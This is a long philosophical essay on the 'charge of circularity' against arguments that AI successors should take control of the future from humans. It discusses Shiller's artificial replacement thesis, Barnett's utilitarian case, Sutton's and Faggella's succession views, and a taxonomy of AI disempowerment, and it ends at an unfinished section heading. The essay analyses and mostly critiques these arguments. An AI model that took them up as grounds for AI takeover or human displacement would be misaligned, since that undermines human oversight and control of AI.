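# Judging an AI Successor by Human Values: The Problem of Circularity

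## The charge of circularity and what it applies to

Some philosophers and technologists hold that humanity should accept an AI successor, meaning one or more AIs that take over control of the future from humans, whether or not humans survive. Their usual argument, called a succession argument, is that the result would be better. People can call a future "better", or an AI "benevolent", only by some standard, and their standards came from human evolution, culture and reflection. Critics conclude that a succession argument relies on the very values that people would have to set aside to accept it. This objection is the charge of circularity. Most parts of the dispute are older than AI. Environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether humans can value nature by any standard but a human one, and philosophers of knowledge have argued for much longer about whether anyone can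 use a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable.

A simple case is Tom Davidson's 2025 essay "Human Takeover Might Be Worse Than AI Takeover", which Wisdom of Crowds quotes in *Humanity Matters*. Davidson writes for Forethought, a website close to the effective altruism movement. He argues that AI will probably concentrate power, and that people should then prefer rule by AI to rule by humans. Humans, he says, "don't come close to living up to our moral standards", and evolution conditioned them to be selfish, whereas current AI tends to be "nice and ethical". The word "our" shows that he is judging AI by human standards.

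Davidson's comparison raises no problem so far, because it applies one standard to two candidates for power and doesn't require anyone to give that standard up. A problem arises if someone adds that the AI is so much better than us that its values should replace ours. The listener can then ask why anyone should use our values to judge the AI if those values are unfit to guide the future.

People close to AI development now seriously debate succession. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), Sigal Samuel reported on an invitation-only symposium held the previous September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its theme was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, defended AI as a tool, the organiser, Daniel Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room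 in the country where most people disagreed with him. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attendance does not prove agreement, as Carson's presence shows. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AIs learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That reason still appeals to something humans value. Samuel makes a brief version of the charge of circularity, objecting that the attendees talk of a more valuable species although value is always value to someone.

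### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the charge runs as follows.

1. A successor ought to take over, because the result would be better.
2. "Better" needs a standard.
3. Every standard that people can apply took shape in humans.
4. So the verdict "better" reports how the successor scores by human values.
5. So the verdict cannot show that human values should give way.

Step 1 is the claim under attack. Step 2 needs stating, obvious as it looks, because speakers often leave out the standard they are judging by. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises (those that supply the standard of judgement) unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual premises. The interviews concern the risks of AI in general,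 so the figures show only that the habit is common in related debates.

Step 3 is safe as a claim about where standards came from, but false as a claim about what they concern. Much confusion comes from conflating the two claims.

The inference to step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. People have many conflicting values and regularly use some to correct others. Someone who cares about fairness, for example, can come to think that loyalty to kin should count for less. Step 5 therefore holds, at most, for human values taken all together. It also concerns values, and one can argue that humans should step aside without arguing that their values should be replaced. The charge applies fully to someone who judges the successor by human values and, on that basis, calls for replacing all of those values, but many succession arguments are more modest.

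The main positions in the debate part company at different steps:

- Derek Shiller, who argues that artificial beings could have better lives than humans, can accept steps 2 to 5. On this view humans should give way, and values that humans already hold are the reason.
- Faggella, and others who look for a standard that owes nothing to human values, deny step 3.
- Moral realists can accept step 3 and deny step 4, because they think a standard that people discovered may still be true independently of them.
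- Those who propose tests of reciprocity, impartial choice or idealised reflection (working out what one would value with more knowledge, time and consistency) deny step 5, at least for the values people have now.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts steps 2 to 5 and concludes that people should judge any successor by human standards, openly.
- Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humanity without a neutral reason, gives grounds for denying step 1 even if the successor really would be better.

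Anyone who still wants to assert step 1 also has to address how exact a successor's values would have to be for the result to be good, and whether people could check those values.

### Three kinds of circle

"Circular" covers at least three different faults, and some of them are not always faults.

One kind of circularity is in the definition. If a supporters' club defines a true fan as someone who attends every match, we learn nothing about fans from its claim that true fans never miss a match. Likewise, if "benevolent" just means "good by our lights", it is trivial that a benevolent AI would be good by our lights. But the definition leaves open the interesting question of whether a particular AI is benevolent. That depends on what the AI does, just as whether a supporter is a true fan depends on their attendance.

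Critics of succession can argue in a circle too. If "better" means "better for humans" only because the critic has chosen to use the word that way, the critic wins the argument by definition. Environmental philosophers have already had this dispute. Holmes Rolston complained that people who tie all value to a valuing subject end up with "a stipulative definition". Callicott (1995), in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, answered that they are expressing a substantive view, rooted in Descartes's division between subjects and objects. On that view, "value" is a verb before it is a noun, and nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything. Samuel's remark that value is always value to someone is a similar view and needs the same kind of defence.

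An argument is circular when one of its premises assumes its conclusion. Suppose a child asks why she has to obey her older brother, and he says, "Because I'm the one you have to obey." A similar argument for AI succession would be that people should adopt the AI's values because the AI, on reflection, ranks them highest. That premise is a reason only for someone who already defers to the AI. A circle is vicious when it deprives an argument of its force in this way. Vicious circles are easy to avoid, and Davidson's case does not contain one.

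The hardest kind of circularity to avoid is relying on a faculty to check that same faculty. A man who worries that his memory is failing might reassure himself by recalling all the times he remembered correctly. His reasoning is not circular in the logical sense, because he has not used "my memory is reliable" as a premise, but he is entitled to his premises only if his memory is reliable. The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity, though the complaint is much older than the name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Descartes met it when he relied on clear and distinct perceptions to show that such perceptions are true. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove reason reliable to asking a man whether he is honest.

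Jonathan Vogel's example of the fuel gauge shows what seems wrong. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. When she sees "F", she concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge read full when the tank was full. After many such occasions, she infers that the gauge is reliable. It may well be, but she never looked in the tank, and her method would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record.

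Alston argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reason to be reliable without this kind of circular reasoning, and that it can even yield a justified belief, provided the source really is reliable. His reservation was that it does not help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because a crystal-ball gazer can also say that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two explanations of when such circular reasoning is a problem, and both bear on succession. The first is that it cannot persuade people who doubt the conclusion, because they will also doubt the premises. Someone who uses human values to decide that humans should stay in charge is also judging those values by themselves, so this circularity alone is no reason to prefer human rule to AI rule.

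The second explanation is that circular reasoning cannot restore trust in a source once there is a specific reason to distrust it. This is a particular problem for an advocate of succession who says that evolution has so distorted human moral judgement that people should stop relying on it, but then relies on it to certify the AI. The more convincing the first claim is, the less reason there is to trust the certification. Davidson can avoid this problem because the quoted complaint is about how humans *behave*, and people who behave badly can still be good judges of behaviour.

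### Human-derived and human-centred standards

A human-derived standard is one that humans came to hold through evolution, culture and reflection, whatever it is about. Concern for animal pain is an example, because it came from human sympathy and argument.

A human-centred standard gives humans extra weight because they are human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) distinguishes a strong form, on which only humans have value as ends in themselves, from a weak form, on which humans have so much more of this value that their interests nearly always take priority. It cites Immanuel Kant, who thought cruelty to a dog might harden a person towards other people. On that view, the dog's suffering matters only through its effects on humans. Someone who thinks the cruelty is wrong because it hurts the dog also uses a standard of human origin, but one with different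 content. If that person also gives equal pains equal weight in every creature, the standard is impartial, because it gives no one extra weight for being human or for being one of us.

Callicott tells the story of Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist who fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish of no use to anglers, and won in the US Supreme Court. People kept asking Pister what good the fish was, and he eventually settled on the reply, "What good are you?" A man did all the valuing in this story, and he valued the fish. Callicott quotes the philosopher Paul Taylor, who makes the general point that humans "must do the valuing", but the value they ascribe to other living things "is not human value".

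Two inferences fail for this reason. The first goes from "all our standards are human" to "so humans come first". According to an outline of Bernard Williams's "The 'Human Prejudice'", humans can take only the human point of view, but that does not settle whether they are more important than other species. The second goes from "you are using human standards" to "you are prejudiced in favour of humans". In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. To support the accusation, Page would have had to show that Musk gave humans extra weight for being human, and an appeal to human values does not show that. Hayward, a political theorist at Edinburgh, argues that every ethic contains some human element that nobody can remove, and that critics of "anthropocentrism" should object to speciesism and human chauvinism instead.

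"Human chauvinism" was originally an insult for ethics that count only human interests. Richard Routley, an Australian philosopher, used it this way in the 1970s and supported his criticism with a thought experiment in which the last person alive sets about destroying every other living thing. This harms no human interest, so it isn't wrong by a wholly human-centred standard, yet it seems wrong. The example also shows that people can apply human-derived standards to a world with no humans left in it, as they would have to when judging some successors.

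In October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, proudly applied the insult to himself. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, he told a Harvard audience that humanity's history of building civilisation justifies its continued control over events. The Salient's writer agreed with this conclusion but complained that Ball had no theory of value to support it. The charge of circularity does not provide such a theory, because the human origin of a standard is no reason to put humans first.

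### Moral realism and its denial

Step 4 depends on what a moral verdict is about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values or believes. Anti-realists deny this, and many hold that moral claims express attitudes or are true only relative to the attitudes of a person or group.

For an anti-realist of that kind, step 4 is close to obvious, because people judging the successor have to use somebody's values and have only their own. A realist can compare moral standards to thermometers, which humans invented but which still measure temperature. If moral judgement works the same way, humans could use standards they developed to reach a correct verdict about a moral fact that did not originate with them.

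However, moral realism does not by itself provide a standard independent of human concerns. Arsenic is poisonous to humans whatever anyone believes, but this fact depends on human bodies. Some moral truths might likewise be independent of opinion but still depend on what humans are. A realist who wants to use moral truth against human values needs truths that don't depend on what humans are, and some way for people to recognise them.

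### Taking over decisions and taking over experience

"Succession" can mean that AIs take over the decisions that shape the future (a succession of control) or that they replace humans as the beings whose experience matters (a succession of experience). Either could happen without the other. An AI that feels nothing might govern billions of contented people, or humans might keep writing the laws in a world where most beings who can suffer are digital.

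Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI disrupts the systems people depend on, and then there is no successor. They also summarise three ways AI could disempower people, as distinguished by Bales (2024): domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to a succession of control, and it could be gentle.

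Calling the outcome "better" requires a different argument in each case. An advocate of a succession of control has to show that the AI would decide well, and if people are still alive, how their lives go is part of the evidence. "Benevolent" has a plain meaning here because the AI has people to be benevolent to. If humans are gone, the new world cannot be better *for* them. An advocate of that outcome has to argue that the lives in it would be better or more numerous than the human lives they replace, and that this matters regardless of who lives them.

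## The welfare argument for replacing humanity

The best-known argument of this kind in academic philosophy is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller argues that once people can build artificial beings with much better lives than ours, humans should let themselves die out so that the planet's resources can go to those beings. He thinks humans are badly equipped to enjoy the things they already think make life good, so his argument doesn't ask anyone to give up human values.

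### Shiller's argument

Shiller starts from two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in whatever morally relevant ways they wish, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for happiness. Such beings could fall in love or enjoy the beauty of a theorem. The controversial claim is that they could be conscious, which Shiller defends only in a footnote. He says that if artificial parts can do the job of neurons, people could assemble a creature that acts just as humans do, and would then be under considerable pressure to think that it has experiences too.

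The second assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age, want things we can't have, give in to temptation against our own interest, and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why every intelligent being should have these faults.

He also needs a moral premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle: if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations by giving up comparatively little, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. He needs the last clause because large policies affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. A person who grows up in a damaged world may exist only because of the policy that damaged it, and if their life is worth living, they can't easily complain that the policy made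 them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Shiller draws his principle from the more familiar Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that people should not improve their own well-being if doing so causes far greater harm to future generations, even if it also changes who will exist. Few people would excuse wrecking the climate for profit on the grounds that the victims would otherwise never have lived. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this principle about harming future generations will struggle to explain why benefiting them is different.

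One explanation may be that harming people does something to them, whereas failing to benefit them merely allows their lives to be worse. Shiller suspects that this distinction seems important only because harm is often intended, and neither principle is about intentions. Another explanation may be that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. He answers that a choice about who will exist brings about either a better-off or a worse-off group, without lowering any particular person's well-being. For such choices, a rule against lowering well-being must therefore be a rule against choosing the worse-off group, which amounts to a rule for choosing the better-off one.

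Shiller adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, people could hardly adopt any of them. But this doesn't show that future benefits are a reason for sacrifice on their own. They may only have enough weight to offset future harms, much as a new school can justify the noise of building it without obliging anyone to build schools. His argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that nobody can separate raising well-being from lowering it when the choice affects who exists.

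The conclusion also resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. A couple with several embryos, for example, would have reason to avoid one with a painful genetic disease. Shiller extends the choice to artificial "children" and thinks it makes no moral difference that they would be made of silicon. He adds his own principle because Savulescu's concerns the next generation, whereas a lasting utopia would benefit every generation after it.

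Savulescu and Kahane, in *Understanding procreative beneficence*, compare the principle's force to that of telling parents to give their child the best education. They think the two best objections are that the principle requires a conception of human well-being and that it relies on impersonal reasons, which are reasons to bring about a better outcome even if it is better for no particular person. Both objections apply to Shiller, who needs a conception of well-being that also covers beings unlike us.

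His Artificial Replacement Thesis holds that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and which use resources more efficiently, they should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to those creatures. He rules out force and suicide. He suggests instead that each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", not that refusing would be wrong or that anyone should stop people having children. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much.

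### Objections and a possible reductio

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that imperfections make human life deeper, because accomplishing difficult things is valuable and perfect beings would find nothing difficult. He grants that obstacles matter, but finds it very unlikely that we happen to have the right amount of misery. He points out that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. Designers could also build in any flaws that were good for their creations, such as gambling problems or a neurotic love life.

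Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that building new beings will probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources could probably support many more good artificial lives.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans, who share a physiology and psychology. He also questions whether it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species itself has value, he says, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough to preserve it.

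That concession weakens the case for extinction. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds with extremely good lives, and giving 0.01% to humans and the rest to digital minds. It estimates that the split would be about 99.99% as good as the best option for maximising total welfare. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If this is roughly right, Shiller's premises support giving artificial beings most of the resources, but eliminating the last humans would add almost no welfare.

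Shiller says that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, which discredits its premises by deriving an unacceptable conclusion from them. Sceptics then have to decide which premise to reject. They could deny that people can create artificial minds, or that people can know they have done so. Shiller finds this very reasonable but points out that it doesn't answer the moral question. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers extreme. Or they could name something valuable in humans that designers cannot reproduce. Naturalness is the obvious candidate, since artificial beings lack it by definition, but he calls treating it as a chief virtue "ad hoc".

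### Where the value judgements come from

Shiller's case depends on a series of judgements about what is good, bad or irrelevant. All of them have a recognisable human source.

| Value judgement | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Ageing, cruelty, rashness and arbitrary bias are defects | How people regard their own lives: they don't feel lucky to be cruel or prone to cancer |
| Joy, love, creativity and insight make a life go well | Things that humans already prize; Shiller offers no theory that explains the list |
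| Overcoming obstacles adds value | Human experience of achievement |
| A world of identical happy beings would lack something | An intuition that Shiller shares with his critics |
| We have reasons to benefit whoever exists later | The common judgement that it is wrong to harm future people for profit |
| Being natural or human doesn't matter in itself | A comparison with racial and sexual bias, which many people have come to reject |

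These judgements come from humans, but none gives humans extra weight for being human, so they can count against humans without contradiction. Shiller also doesn't use them to argue for discarding human values, so the full charge of circularity doesn't apply to him. He imagines successors who are caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured, which is roughly how humans would like to be.

The last row of the table is the most disputable. Shiller trusts human attitudes when people think that cancer is bad and love is good, but when they want humanity to continue, he attributes this to attachment and warns that similar attachments lead to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. That is a reason to be suspicious of the attachment. But people have many attachments that hardly anyone regards as prejudice, such as those to their friends. Shiller offers little to show that attachment to humanity is different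 from these, beyond the comparison with sex and race and the failure of the objections he considered.

Shiller also can't claim any authority above human values. If someone cares more about the continuation of human culture than about the welfare of beings who don't exist yet, he can only appeal to other things this person believes. Moral arguments usually work like that, but this makes his conclusion only as secure as the human judgements behind it. If those judgements leave out something important, designers who rely on them will leave it out of every successor they build.

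Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, propose digital successors as insurance against human extinction, and accept a similar limit on them. They concede that machine learning couldn't guarantee much better successors, because these would be based on human concepts in all relevant respects. They also call the choice of traits extremely problematic, since people disagree about morality. They hope machine learning could make the choice less controversial, though someone would still have to decide whose judgements the system should learn from.

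Shiller first assumes that people can build a successor with whatever traits they choose. This assumption also removes the need to check what they have actually built, which someone would have to do with a real successor.

### Three successors and no single winner

Shiller can talk about "better lives" without a theory of what makes a life better because he imagines beings who have all the good things at once. Designers who had to choose between good things would need a theory. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes three main theories. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better, not merely because people want or enjoy them.

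Imagine three populations that cost the same to run:

- The Baskers feel intense pleasure all day. They know nothing, do nothing and want almost nothing.
- The Stargazers strongly want there to be at least fourteen stars, and there are. They feel nothing at all.
- The Scholars make discoveries and have deep friendships. They enjoy themselves slightly more than they suffer, and about a third of their ambitions fail.

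The Stargazers' preference comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who use it to show how easily designers could satisfy a digital mind.

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | Baskers | Scholars | Stargazers |
| Desire satisfaction | Stargazers | Scholars | Baskers |
| Objective list of knowledge, friendship and achievement | Scholars | Baskers and Stargazers tie | Baskers and Stargazers tie |

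Small changes to a theory can alter the ranking. Adding pleasure to the objective list would put the Baskers ahead of the Stargazers. Some desire theorists exclude preferences they find unreasonable, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, and they might exclude the Stargazers' preference too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that objective list theorists also have to say who should decide what goes on the list, and whether it is permissible to override people who want something else.

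A mistake here could be disastrous. If hedonism is true, the Stargazers have no welfare, and replacing happy humans with them would be a complete loss. A desire theorist might consider the same replacement a great gain. This dispute already arises for existing AI. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that agents built around language models have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers, and that such agents can have well-being without being conscious. In one of its examples, a character in a simulated town has the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invites every resident and asks what activities they would like. A hedonist would say this was good for the character only if the character enjoyed doing it.

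Shiller could reply that designers should aim for beings who feel joy, get what they want and achieve a great deal, so that they do better than humans on all three theories. Shulman and Bostrom give some reasons to think this is possible. For example, a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, an imbalance that designers wouldn't have to copy.

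This is a good reply to someone who doubts that any successor could have better lives than ours. But it doesn't settle which successor to build, because Shiller also appeals to the efficient use of resources. A hedonist who cares about efficiency will object to paying for the Scholars' libraries when the same money could support more Baskers.

### Barnett's utilitarian case

Shiller assumes that people get the successor they design. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett considered what would happen if they didn't, and AIs ended up with preferences that humans don't share. He judged these "unaligned" AIs by total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. He tentatively concluded that they are not clearly worse than AIs that share human preferences, so by this standard aligning AI might be roughly neutral.

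A utilitarian might prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones because they are more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create happy beings. Barnett doubts both claims. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so he expects consciousness to arise in sophisticated minds generally. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch. Few humans aim to create happy beings, and people breed animals mostly to eat them. AIs trained on human writing would probably learn human moral concepts, and Barnett thinks they could be more utilitarian than humans are.

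Some critics replied to Barnett that a being that sets out to create happy lives could produce far more welfare with the same computing power than one that feels satisfied while doing something else. So it matters who will have that aim, and these critics expect thoughtful humans, after long reflection, to come closer to it than AIs. Barnett answered that an AI's selfish happiness counts as much as happiness that someone creates out of altruism.

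Another critic offered a toy model. Suppose that a million sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humans in general would give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. Now take an unaligned AI that holds S sets of values, drawn at random from the million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. Its expected weight is the product of the two, 1/1,000,000, which is a thousand times smaller than its weight in the aligned AI.

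Barnett objected that similar reasoning would count against future generations of humans, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critic thought future humans would still be closer to us, because pleasure, pain and empathy probably help explain why some people become utilitarians, and AIs may lack them. The thousandfold gap depends on the random draw, and would shrink if training on human text gave AIs some human preferences as well as human concepts. Nobody knows how much it does this, which supports Barnett, who claims only that the matter is very uncertain.

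Barnett is not a moral realist and doesn't present utilitarianism as a truth above human values, so he too avoids the full charge of circularity. But he judges AI by a theory that he acknowledges most humans don't hold, and people who reject the theory have no reason to accept his verdict. He also thinks it would be a tragedy if AI killed everyone alive now, and that aligning AI is clearly valuable from their point of view.

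### Whether new lives can make up for killing

Philosophers have discussed whether new lives can make up for such deaths mostly in connection with animals. Peter Singer argued that beings without self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if you also create another whose life will contain at least as much good. He denied this of persons (self-aware beings with some capacity for reason) because they want to go on living.

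A new person would also want to live, so it isn't obvious why satisfying that desire couldn't make up for frustrating the existing person's. Singer answered that creating a desire is like running up a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. For example, we don't make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water to drink.

McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, rejects this answer because, if satisfying a desire only cancelled a debt, getting what we want could never make our lives good. He argues instead that persons have an especially strong interest in continuing to live, because they have close psychological connections to their future selves and usually have a lot of good ahead of them. He thinks the reason to respect this interest is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefits by creating someone new.

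However, it isn't stronger than the reason to create any number of new people. To avoid the conclusion that we could kill one person for the sake of a vast and happy population, McMahan adds a deontological constraint, a rule against certain acts even when they would have better results. This rule forbids harming or killing people who have not made themselves liable to it.

McMahan doesn't regard this constraint as absolute. He allows that replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions, but thinks this never happens in practice. With a digital successor, however, the number of good lives at stake could be enormous, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, people could copy digital minds as fast as they could supply the hardware. Someone who wants the constraint to protect humanity in that case may have to make it stronger than McMahan does.

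Shiller's proposal doesn't violate the constraint, because nobody kills anyone. McMahan agrees with him that there is some moral reason to create a well-off individual rather than no one, but warns against drawing conclusions about *how many* people should exist from cases in which the number stays the same. Creating someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who will live to 60 may matter as much as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. It is much harder to believe that creating an extra person who will live for 60 years matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who will live for another 60. Shiller therefore needs to be careful when he favours artificial beings on the grounds that the same resources could support more of them.

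He also has to show that replacement would make existing people only slightly worse off, since the Future Beneficence Principle applies only in that case. He thinks the last humans could live in comfort. A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests they might still lose a great deal. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a catastrophe will kill everyone else thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their value, because part of the point of curing a disease or making art is that it will matter to people later.

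In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher uses this to argue for building artificial descendants. He says they would be hardier than biological children and so more likely to carry on what we care about, which would make our own lives more meaningful. He acknowledges that his argument rests on the benefit to us, and he requires the descendants to have values, interests and plans similar to ours. If he is right, the last humans might be content to leave the world to the Scholars, but they would have little reason to be content to leave it to the Stargazers.

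## Standards said to owe nothing to human values

Shiller, Barnett and Danaher all judge a successor by things that at least some humans already value, such as happiness or the survival of their projects. Other advocates of succession think human values are too narrow for this and want a standard that comes from the universe instead. They usually propose intelligence, complexity, the spread of life or the next stage of evolution. If any of these standards worked, people could call a successor better without relying on human values, and the charge of circularity would fail at step 3.

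### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI learns from rewards by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable:

- No organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
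- They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AIs, or humans who have used AI to augment themselves. Patel accepted all four claims, though some are open to doubt. For example, governments that disagree about most things might still agree to limit AI.

Sutton also wants people to welcome succession. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says that people can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that if they do, they should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to arrive, but thinks they will be an "unalloyed good" for the world.

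Saying that something will happen is different from saying that people should embrace it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the change. Minazzi (2025), in *On the Wertfreiheit of science*, describes this as turning an "is" into an "ought to be" surreptitiously. To justify the move, an argument needs a premise about what is good. "Smoking will shorten your life" is a reason to quit only if a longer life is worth having. Sutton would need a premise like "people should embrace whatever is inevitable", which is hard to believe, since few people think they should embrace death because it is inevitable.

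Sutton told Patel that his own argument allows for both good and bad futures. His four claims would be just as true in the bad futures, so they can't be evidence that we are heading for a good one. Patel compared the situation to Russia in the 1900s, when someone could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

Inevitability matters for planning because if people can't prevent succession, they have reason to work on making it go well. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, reports Sutton's hope that a careful transition could give our species a "comfortable retirement". But if succession will happen whatever anyone thinks, nobody needs to argue people into accepting it, and if their acceptance would help bring it about, it isn't inevitable. Sutton also says that change should be voluntary, which requires that people be able to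 refuse it.

His case for welcoming succession therefore has to rest on something else. He gives one reason he calls human-centric: people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success. He then suggests setting aside being human and taking "the point of view of the universe". From there, he sees a transition from replication to design. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it as they liked, and the minds they built could design others. He counts this as one of four great stages of the universe, in a history that runs from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed beings.

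The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also wrote about the point of view of the universe, but he was making a moral claim, that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Sutton is describing a sequence of events. Even if he has the sequence right, it shows only that design came after replication. A later stage, such as stars after dust, is an improvement only if someone prefers it.

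Much of what Sutton says elsewhere in the interview appeals to ordinary human values. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", warns against feeling entitled, and wants to avoid conflict over how the future should go. When Patel suggests giving AI "prosocial" values, Sutton asks whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. The question is fair, but it raises a difficulty for anybody who hopes to judge succession from the universe's point of view.

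### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium on the subject, has tried harder to say what a successor should be like. Sutner and Ajao, who host an AI podcast for the publisher TechTarget, quote his definition of a worthy successor as a being that is more capable and intelligent than all of humanity, is better able to survive, "and (subsequently)" has more moral value. He told them that such an intelligence could keep "the torch of life" alive by populating galaxies and perhaps escaping into other dimensions. Like Sutton, he doubts that humans will have much control over what happens, and he hopes for "a nice way of bowing out".

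Faggella's argument depends mostly on the word "subsequently". Capability, intelligence and the ability to survive are facts about what a being can do. Faggella needs a further premise to derive the being's moral value from those facts, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

Most people think a human life matters more than a frog's. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some future being's life could matter more than ours in the same way. One possible premise is that our greater capacities explain why we matter more than frogs. If they do, a successor with still greater capacities might matter more than us.

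But the capacities in Faggella's definition are a poor guide to moral value among the beings we know. Some bacteria survive conditions that would kill any human, chess programs beat every grandmaster, and an adult crow can do more than a newborn baby, yet hardly anyone thinks that any of these matters more than a child. When people explain why humans matter more than frogs, they tend to mention love, long-term plans or depth of feeling. They choose these capacities over others because they already value them.

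Faggella's term for what a successor should have more of is *potentia*, Latin for "power". It covers roughly the abilities that come first in his definition, the ones by which a being acts and survives. Critical Legal Thinking's *Power (potentia)* (2013) calls the term a key element of the theory of natural right developed by the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza thought that a thing's natural right extends as far as its power, so that big fish eat small fish by natural right, though he didn't mean this as praise. He also denied that things are good or bad in themselves. Music, for example, is good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. When he equated virtue with power, he meant a being's power to act from its own nature, which is good for that being. On this view, a successor's great potentia would be good for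 the successor, but that gives humans no reason to make way for it.

At the symposium, Faggella asked the audience to choose between tying their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" forever and asking "the cosmic questions". He described consciousness as a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. An AI might carry it much further and have blissful experiences that we can't. This version makes it easy to explain why more consciousness would be good, because people value conscious experience, and bliss in particular. But that explanation makes it a grander form of Shiller's argument, and just as dependent on human values.

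In *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, Faggella introduces the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, who begins from the claim that humanity is not the centre of value. Pister could have agreed with this while saving his pupfish. The claim rules out human-centred standards but not human-derived ones.

### What would maximise each measure

Another way to test a measure is to imagine a successor that produces as much of the measured quantity as physics allows, and ask whether anyone would want the result.

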